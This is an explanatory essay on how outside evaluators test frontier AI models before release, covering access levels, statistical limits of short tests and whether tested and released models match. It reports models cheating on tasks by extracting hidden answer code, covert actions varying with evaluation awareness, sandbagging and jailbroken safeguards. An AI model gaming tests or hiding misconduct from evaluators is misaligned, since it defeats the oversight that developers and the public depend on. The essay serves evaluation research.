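# Trust and verification when outside evaluators test AI models before release

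## What outside evaluators do before an AI model is released

In outside evaluation before release, the company that trained a new AI model (the developer) lets a separate organisation (the outside evaluator) test it before the public can use it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also test their own models at length. Outside evaluators repeat or extend part of that work, mostly looking for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers often agree to outside testing without being legally required to (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

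The practice is only a few years old. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluator's model reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced twelve of the fifteen reports in partnership with a developer. For the other three, it tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen) without the companies' involvement.

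### The evaluators and their vocabulary

Four evaluators come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that reports funding of £66 million a year. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and has concentrated on national security since 2025.

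None of these bodies licenses models. When the British institute was new, the trade association techUK (2024) described the institute's tests as early warnings of potential harm and stressed that the institute did not intend them to label a system "safe" or "unsafe".

Evaluators test a model whose responses are determined by its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and two checkpoints of a model with the same name can behave differently. The weights normally stay on the developer's computers, and evaluators send requests to them through a remote interface called an API. The system that answers these requests is called the served model, and it may include filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights.

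Evaluators distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internals and fine-tune it, which means training it further.

Developers try to stop misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. If a tester asks such a model for help with a weapon and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards blocked the request but very little about what the model can do without them. To let testers measure those capabilities, developers sometimes supply a helpful-only variant, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as a model that answers any request, even a harmful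 one.

Evaluators use these materials to run several kinds of tests. Hurel and colleagues list tests of dangerous capabilities, propensities (whether a model deceives or sabotages), safeguards under attack, and "human uplift", the extra help a model gives a malicious person with a real task.

### One engagement, day by day

An engagement starts with a contract. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential information. The excerpts also require the evaluator to submit any publication for written approval. Evaluators have their own confidentiality systems too. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels, from public to internally siloed.

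METR has published a dated record of its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 4 November METR got access to an early checkpoint. A day later it also got access to the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and its training. METR received a newer checkpoint on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as the final one. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and dated the finished one 19 November.

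The main test was a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, for which METR had estimates of how long a skilled person would take. The model attempted them all, and METR fitted a curve relating its success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-5, had scored 2 hours 17 minutes. METR judged this an ordinary step along an existing trend. It concluded that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or of keeping itself running on its own while people tried to shut it down. The evaluation did not cover misuse, persuasion, weapons or alignment (whether the model's goals match its developer's).

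OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the text. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI made the decision to release the model.

Engagements vary widely around this pattern. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) got the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. Testers with less standing may get a few days and one shared, rate-limited connection, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded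 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

### From a clean test to a safe release

If an evaluator reports that it found no serious danger, most readers will conclude that the model now on sale is acceptably safe in the respect tested. That conclusion goes further beyond the evaluator's finding than it seems to.

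Tests can show that a model has a capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a practice network, evaluators learn only that it failed under those conditions, with those tools and in that number of attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. UK AISI likewise accepts that evaluations cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe.

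Getting from failure on a test to safety in the world therefore takes extra premises, and authors of test reports tend to leave them out. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: their published results often look strong, and the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate safety. OpenAI itself now holds that the most useful evaluation reports state which claim the test was set up to check, and what evidence there is that the result is valid. For a test before release, the inference goes through if five things are true:

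1. The model that the evaluator tested is the model that the developer released.
2. The model showed its full ability during the test.
3. The model's safeguards faced attacks as serious as those they will meet in use.
4. The test was long and deep enough to find the danger if it was there.
5. The evaluator could report what it found.

The second premise can fail even when nobody is at fault, because getting a model to do its best takes work with prompts, tools and sometimes further training. Evaluators call this work elicitation. The premise can also fail because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it on its own.

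The third premise matters more when the underlying model is capable of causing harm. If a helpful-only variant, properly elicited, cannot plan a cyberattack, it hardly matters how easily an attacker could get around the ordinary version's refusals. But if the variant can plan one, the case for release depends entirely on the safeguards, and a tester who has not seriously attacked them cannot say whether the model is safe.

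The fourth premise also assumes that the testers thought of the right threats and that their practice tasks stand in properly for the real ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats these assumptions separately. The measurement itself can also be unreliable, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, far outside the range METR's tasks can measure, if cheating counted as success. METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement.

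The fifth premise is that an evaluator's report of no danger is evidence of safety only to the extent that the evaluator would have reported any danger it found. If the developer can block unfavorable findings, their absence is much weaker evidence of safety.

The inference needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. A reader who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9⁵). The remaining 41% is the chance that the clean test result doesn't support the conclusion. The model may still be harmless in that case, so 41% is not the chance that it is dangerous.

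An invented case shows how a little more training can make an evaluation's findings out of date. A developer named Larch trains a model and gives an evaluator three weeks with it, a helpful-only variant and complete freedom to publish. The evaluator sets 40 practice break-ins modelled on a hospital's network, and the model manages two, both trivial. The testers also get past the safeguards within a day, but this seems to matter little with a model this weak. They report no serious danger. Larch then trains the model for ten more days to improve its programming and releases it under the same name. The released model can carry out 23 of the 40 break-ins, and it has the same safeguards that the testers got past.

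Only the first premise is false. The report is accurate about the checkpoint the evaluator tested, but the conclusion about the released model is false. Nobody at Larch lied; the staff thought the extra training was routine. Rereading the test data would not reveal the error, because the data would be the same if Larch had released the tested checkpoint unchanged.

The sixth requirement is continued access, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on outside tests of future models too. Developers mostly grant access by choice. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

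### Trusting a statement and verifying it

An evaluator can come to believe one of these premises by trusting the developer, which means accepting a statement because of who made it, or by verifying the statement, which means making an observation that would probably have come out differently if the statement were false. For example, Larch's evaluator could have asked whether its checkpoint was the one due for release and trusted a sincere "yes", or it could have verified the answer by comparing the tested weights with the released ones.

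Outside evaluators currently take a lot on trust. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says OpenAI assured it, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model, that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results. METR states that it assumed these assurances were true and did not independently verify them. It also relied on OpenAI to tell it which checkpoint was final and that a bug might have affected that checkpoint. When cheating spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

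Such assurances are useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 raised METR's confidence that its results were not misleading. That seems reasonable, because a company is less likely to be careless in a specific written answer than in a general one, and is easier to hold to it later. METR could also partly check some of the answers. For example, OpenAI asserted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's capabilities fitted the existing trend, and METR's own measurement agreed. But an unchecked assurance can't do much to persuade a reader who already doubts the developer giving it.

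In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels, which differ largely in how much the auditor accepts from the company without verifying it. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

I think even an honest developer has a lot to gain from verification, and something to fear from relying on trust instead.

 

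An honest developer and a dishonest one can make the same claim about a test, so outsiders who can't tell them apart will discount both. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also argue that credible outside checks would let customers, insurers and investors commit with more confidence. Developers can't solve the problem by publishing everything, because some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for letting evaluators see what it cannot publish and having them share their reasoned conclusions.

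Honest developers also make mistakes. OpenAI happened to notice the bug of 12 November and pass it on. Charnock and colleagues add that with better access, evaluators miss fewer real dangers and are less likely to report a danger that isn't there, an error that a careful developer has every reason to want corrected.

The main drawback of deep access is the security risk. Someone with that access could leak a developer's methods or misuse a helpful-only variant, and Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, also list theft of the model itself as a risk. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal protections can probably contain such risks, but setting them up takes staff time that developers may not have. If a developer in Larch's position were willing to prove which weights it released but not to hand them over, it would want a check that confirms this without exposing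 anything else.

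## What short and limited tests can rule out

Suppose the model that Larch first handed over had failed all 40 practice break-ins instead of managing two. That would be some evidence that it couldn't break into a hospital's network. The strength of that evidence would depend on the statistics of 40 attempts, how hard the evaluator worked to get the model's best performance, and how much the developer let the evaluator see.

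### No successes in n attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find which success rates a run of failures rules out, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The result, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n unless n is small. For 40 failures in 40 attempts, the bound is about 7%, which rules out a success rate of 10% but not one of 5%.

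Short tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator who makes 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing this (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and would need about 3,000 runs to cut that chance to 5%. If customers ran the released model a million times, it would sabotage their work about 1,000 times.

Even if all n attempts in a test fail, the result also gives little assurance against an attacker who can make n attempts. If the true success rate of attacks on Larch's model is at the 7% bound, an attacker who makes 40 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

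The attempts in a real test are seldom independent, either. Suppose the evaluator had set only ten break-ins and run each one four times, and that the model either knows how to do a given break-in or doesn't. Repeating a failed break-in then adds no information, so the effective sample size is 10 and the upper bound rises to 26%.

### Weak elicitation

These bounds hold only under the conditions of the test. If the evaluator's elicitation was weak, someone else might get a success rate far above the bound from the same model, and no one could tell this from the test data.

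Limiting a model's computing budget can create a large gap between its test results and what it can do with more compute. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested models on the same tasks with increasing budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. If an evaluator tests a model on one of those tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which UK AISI used in earlier work, the model will fail practically every time. After 300 failures, the upper bound on its success rate is 1%. That bound is correct for runs capped at 2.5 million tokens, but it is almost no help in estimating how often an attacker who uses 20 million would succeed. More runs at the same cap would reduce the sampling error without showing what the model can do with a larger budget.

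Token caps have a large effect on headline numbers. UK AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to 14 hours. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first because the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model finished the institute's practice network "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

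An evaluator can partly check for this problem by raising the budget until the score stops rising. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so a low score there is stronger evidence of a model's limits than one that is still rising. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can in programming and hacking. Even a score that has levelled off might rise again with better tools or further training.

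Large token budgets also make it harder to collect enough runs. An evaluator making 3,000 runs of 50 million tokens each needs 150 billion tokens, which would take 104 days through a connection limited to a million tokens a minute (an invented figure). Money is also a constraint. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, costs up to $2,829 on a leading model. UK AISI suggests that evaluators stop sampling tasks whose results are already precise and use the saved resources on tasks whose results are still uncertain. That helps, but if a behaviour never appears, evaluators still need about 3,000 runs to rule out that it occurs more than once in 1,000 runs.

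### Ruling out a danger with easier tasks

A short test can rule out a lot when the model is weak. If a model can't do an easy task that a dangerous project would require, even with good elicitation, the evaluator doesn't need to test the whole project. Anthropic used to argue this way about automated AI research. A model that failed the company's set of research tasks probably lacked the abilities to speed up research much.

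Anthropic no longer counts this set of tasks as evidence that a model is below its risk threshold, because recent models score too high on it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (one underlying model, released with and without extra safeguards), Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the tasks.

METR, an outside evaluator, gave a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 a quick test on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not set the bound. The evaluator still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on trends, mistakes it saw the model make and a small amount of extra information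 from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion mainly because its own staff had used the model extensively, and the model had not come close to replacing the company's senior researchers. An outsider with API access for a week has no comparable experience.

### How long evaluators get

Developers often don't disclose how long a test lasted. The British government doesn't either, and it gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most useful collection of public figures. Most of the figures come from METR's reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Claude Opus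 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
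| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues describe UK AISI and Apollo Research's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one passage and as one week in another. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the longest continuous access as more than two weeks and at most three for a developer whose testers included METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI and CAISI. None of the tests in the table lasted 20 working days, the period the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

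These figures cover only cases that someone chose to disclose, so they can't establish an industry-wide trend. But they fit what testers told Axios in 2026, when some said they now got days instead of weeks. Testers on a shared connection quickly hit its usage cap, so they couldn't finish large evaluations before release. Occasionally an evaluator gets no time at all. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing.

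Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. These evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones, build the software that a particular model needs to work well as an agent, or repeat a test that went wrong. So a short window both reduces the number of runs and weakens elicitation.

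Apollo Research expected that the experiments it had in mind for Claude Opus 4.6 would take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment of the model, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. This left readers with less information about the model, but it avoided a rushed test that they could have mistaken for a reassuring one.

### Depth of access and information

Extra weeks of testing do little to reveal a danger that doesn't show in a model's outputs alone. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can create such a danger. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to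 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who couldn't edit the reasoning would have measured a rate near 13.2% in the first case, however many runs they made.

Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough to detect evaluation awareness either. Anthropic found it in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8% in what the model wrote and 6.5% in its internal signals.

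Deeper access can also reduce the number of runs a tester needs. If the API returns the probability of each possible next token, a tester can sometimes calculate how likely a particular answer is without running the model until it appears. This works best for short answers, because a long act of sabotage can take too many forms for the tester to add up their probabilities.

Information about a model changes how an evaluator should interpret its failures. A model may refuse a question because of a hidden instruction, and an evaluator who can read that instruction won't mistake the refusal for ignorance. An evaluator who sees that the developer's own tests produced much higher scores learns that the outside elicitation was weak. Charnock and colleagues sort useful information into four kinds: training data, the settings and tools of the released system, the developer's internal test results,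 and its safeguards.

They define three access levels, each combining model access, information and time. Their grey-box level is broad and includes fine-tuning a model on the evaluator's own data. Only their white-box level gives full control, including the freedom to choose what the fine-tuning optimises.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, reasoning traces, checkpoints, a helpful-only variant, and a way to turn filters off | Mostly outlines, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
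| AL2 | Grey-box: adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 working days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: adds all internal signals, custom fine-tuning and full access to the filters | Adds full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

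Even AL1 requires more than a week of access, so a week with a helpful-only variant and full reasoning traces does not meet it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues believed that AL2 was clearly feasible for developers, but that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

A developer can make up for some limits on a test but not all. Giving an evaluator token probabilities, for example, lets them learn more from a short test, but a large set of internal documents doesn't help an evaluator who has no time to read it. Some problems, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger), are very hard to find from a model's outputs, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset.

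Hurel and colleagues use the same AL labels as Charnock and colleagues, but they put raw reasoning traces and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) at AL2 instead of AL1. A developer that reports "AL1 access" should therefore list what it provided.

Testers who have to wait for the public release are worse off than those at any of these levels. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several organisations that tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 this way. The system refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A low score might therefore have come from the filters or from Opus 4.8.

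### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR couldn't produce a usable number for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had good access by the standards of 2026. Besides the model versions and reasoning traces already described, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on how to set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

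When METR excluded the cheating attempts, its estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is nearly 900 times the bottom, compared with less than five times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for finding a strong model's limit.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. Each depends on how well METR detected cheating and how it handled the cheating it found. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its ability. More runs of the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and enough long ones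 to find the limit of what it could do.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had caught the misconduct and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that behaved much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an outside test before release can't determine whether such a model is better behaved or just better at hiding misconduct, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

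### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who probes the safeguards learns how to defeat them, and that knowledge could leak. Token probabilities can reveal design secrets, and researchers have used them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses control of its safeguards as well as its investment. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, so it has good reason not to hand out more copies.

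Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, reply that developers should match each kind of access to its particular risks. They rate the risk of model theft as medium when a tester can only send queries, since the answers could help train a copy, and as high when a tester can read the weights. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. These ratings are indicative and rest on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. Many of the incidents didn't involve outside evaluators. In one incident, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

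Meta had handed over the weights themselves, but a developer can usually avoid this, because an API can return token probabilities or carry out fine-tuning while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging what evaluators do, giving them credentials that expire automatically, and limiting each evaluator's access to what the test requires. For the most sensitive work, they suggest secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its operator can't look into. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are still too cumbersome and inefficient for developers to rely on at scale.

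Apollo Research wants to reverse the burden of proof. It argues that if a developer's own testers relied on a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Security is a better argument against deep access than against long access. Hurel and colleagues see some added risk in prolonged querying because a tester can gradually accumulate information. But an evaluator with black-box access for three days doesn't become much more dangerous by keeping it for 20. The extra time mainly takes up staff hours and delays the release. Charnock and colleagues think a dedicated contact person and standard terms would save some of the staff time. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wrote on X that harm can already occur during training and internal testing. Axios cites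 his point in reporting calls for outside tests to begin during training. Starting early would make it easier to meet release dates, but it would also leave more time for changes like the ones Larch made after its test.

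## What counts as the same model

Larch's evaluator tested one set of weights, but the public got a more capable set under the same name. In many real cases, something also changes between test and release, and whether the test still applies depends on what people mean by "the same model."

"The same model" can mean three things. Two models have the same weights if every learned number in one equals the corresponding number in the other. Two served models are the same system if everything around the weights matches as well: hidden instructions, filters, tools, the routing of requests, and the reasoning budget, which is how much computing the model may use before it answers. Two models have the same behaviour for a given purpose if their answers don't differ enough to matter for it.

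Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give a formal version of sameness in behaviour. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a model answers prompt x with text y. A provider that advertises one model and may be running another is honest, in their definition, if

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x from π

where P_spec describes the advertised model, P_actual describes whatever answers, and π is the range of prompts that the user sends. A safety evaluator can usually accept small differences, as long as they wouldn't change the conclusion. But the choice of π matters a great deal. Two models may give matching answers about recipes and homework and very different ones to a request for malware.

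Two copies of the same system always have the same weights, because the weights are part of the system, but no other kind of sameness guarantees another. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing to run several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% achieved by experts' consensus answers, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly above it, at 81.67%. Conversely, a compressed copy can have different weights and still write text that is very hard to tell from the original's. An unchanged system that searches the web can also behave differently next month if the web has changed.

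### Which kind of sameness a safety claim needs

Suppose a developer says that someone who stole the model couldn't use it to design a weapon. The thief would remove the filters and choose the tools and the computing budget, so testing this claim requires the same weights and elicitation at least as good as the thief's. The tester doesn't need to use the same hidden instructions as the public product.

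Differences in filters matter a lot if the claim is that customers can't get weapons advice from the product. An attacker who fails against one filter may get past another, so evaluators need to test this claim on the system that customers will use.

A claim that the model rarely deceives its users is about behaviour, so it can still hold after the weights change if the new model behaves the same way with the prompts and tools that users have. But when deception is very rare, showing that two models behave alike would take thousands of runs, so keeping the weights and settings fixed is often easier.

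### Six changes between test and use

| Change | Same weights? | Same system? | What the earlier test still supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a late checkpoint further | No | No | Capabilities that the test found, probably, but not the absence of others |
| The developer compresses the model | No | No | Most capability findings, probably |
| The evaluator tests a helpful-only variant | Sometimes | No | Capability findings, but nothing about refusals |
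| A router sends some requests to a smaller model | For some requests | Only if the test used the same router | An average over both models |
| The developer adds a filter | Yes | No | Capability findings, but nothing about the new safeguards |
| The developer updates the model a month after release | Usually not | No | Findings about the older version |

Developers often train a model further after a test. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that, according to OpenAI, differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its tests on the released model. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI what it calls a "representative launch checkpoint", but it is unclear from that phrase how closely the checkpoint matched the released model. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February,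 according to miclchen.

Developers' own results can also mix checkpoints. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of searching 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging and finding no explicit cases. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. If each snapshot supplied a quarter of them, only 250 came from the final model. Even if the search would have caught every case, the 95% upper bound on that model's rate of explicit sandbagging would be about 1.2%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 transcripts had come from it.

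Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs faster and needs less memory. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies. The classifiers were right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same method had been right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models of one series. The prompts came from ordinary chats, so the result suggests that quantisation barely changes ordinary conversation. It doesn't show that a quantised model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation might affect safety.

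Evaluators use helpful-only variants because they refuse less than the released model. When CAISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, they used the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals when the launch version refused. Developers can also cite the difference to put a bad result in context. After OpenAI models reached the public internet during outside cyber tests, OpenAI pointed out that the testers had used reduced-safeguard configurations unlike ordinary deployment. That is relevant to the risk from ordinary customers' use, but it doesn't lessen concern about what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

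When a router splits requests between models, the average score can understate what the strongest model can do. Suppose a large model completes 60% of an evaluator's tasks and a small one 20%, and the router sends 30% of requests to the small one. The evaluator measures 48%, but an attacker who learns to phrase requests so that they always reach the large model gets 60%. Routing can also change with demand, because a provider may move requests to another model when the main one is overloaded.

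GPT-5.5's safeguards changed after they were tested. The Decoder reports that UK AISI broke them, OpenAI updated them several times, and a configuration problem then kept UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says its own external testers confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this leaves the public with only OpenAI's word. The updates probably helped, but they meant that UK AISI's findings about the safeguards no longer applied, although its findings about GPT-5.5's hacking ability still did.

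Models keep changing after release too. In the system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI says that it continually iterates on its models, and that its scores for older ones come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. A test result therefore needs a date and a version as well as a model name. Some entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also specify the reasoning level, the number format of the weights, or the software that connects the model to its tools.

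### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

Arena, called LMArena in 2025, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena's leaderboard. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The version people could download was a different model.

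Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many users soon commented that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the hidden instructions that Meta recommended. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

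LMArena already had a rule that seemed to prevent this. It says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Maverick was publicly available, but the version with the high score wasn't, so whether the rule covered it depended on what counted as the same model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers who want an early score to confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. It also marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

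The gap was larger and more complicated with OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. In December 2024 it tested a preview of o3, which scored 76% with a limited computing budget and 88% with a much larger one. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

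ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the released o3 and the preview, based largely on information from OpenAI. The released o3 was a different model, could take images as input, and had less computing available for each answer. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products, and hadn't trained it directly on the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, 75% of which was included in the preview's training. Nobody can tell from the scores how much each difference contributed to the change in scores. The label "low" also meant different things in the two tests.

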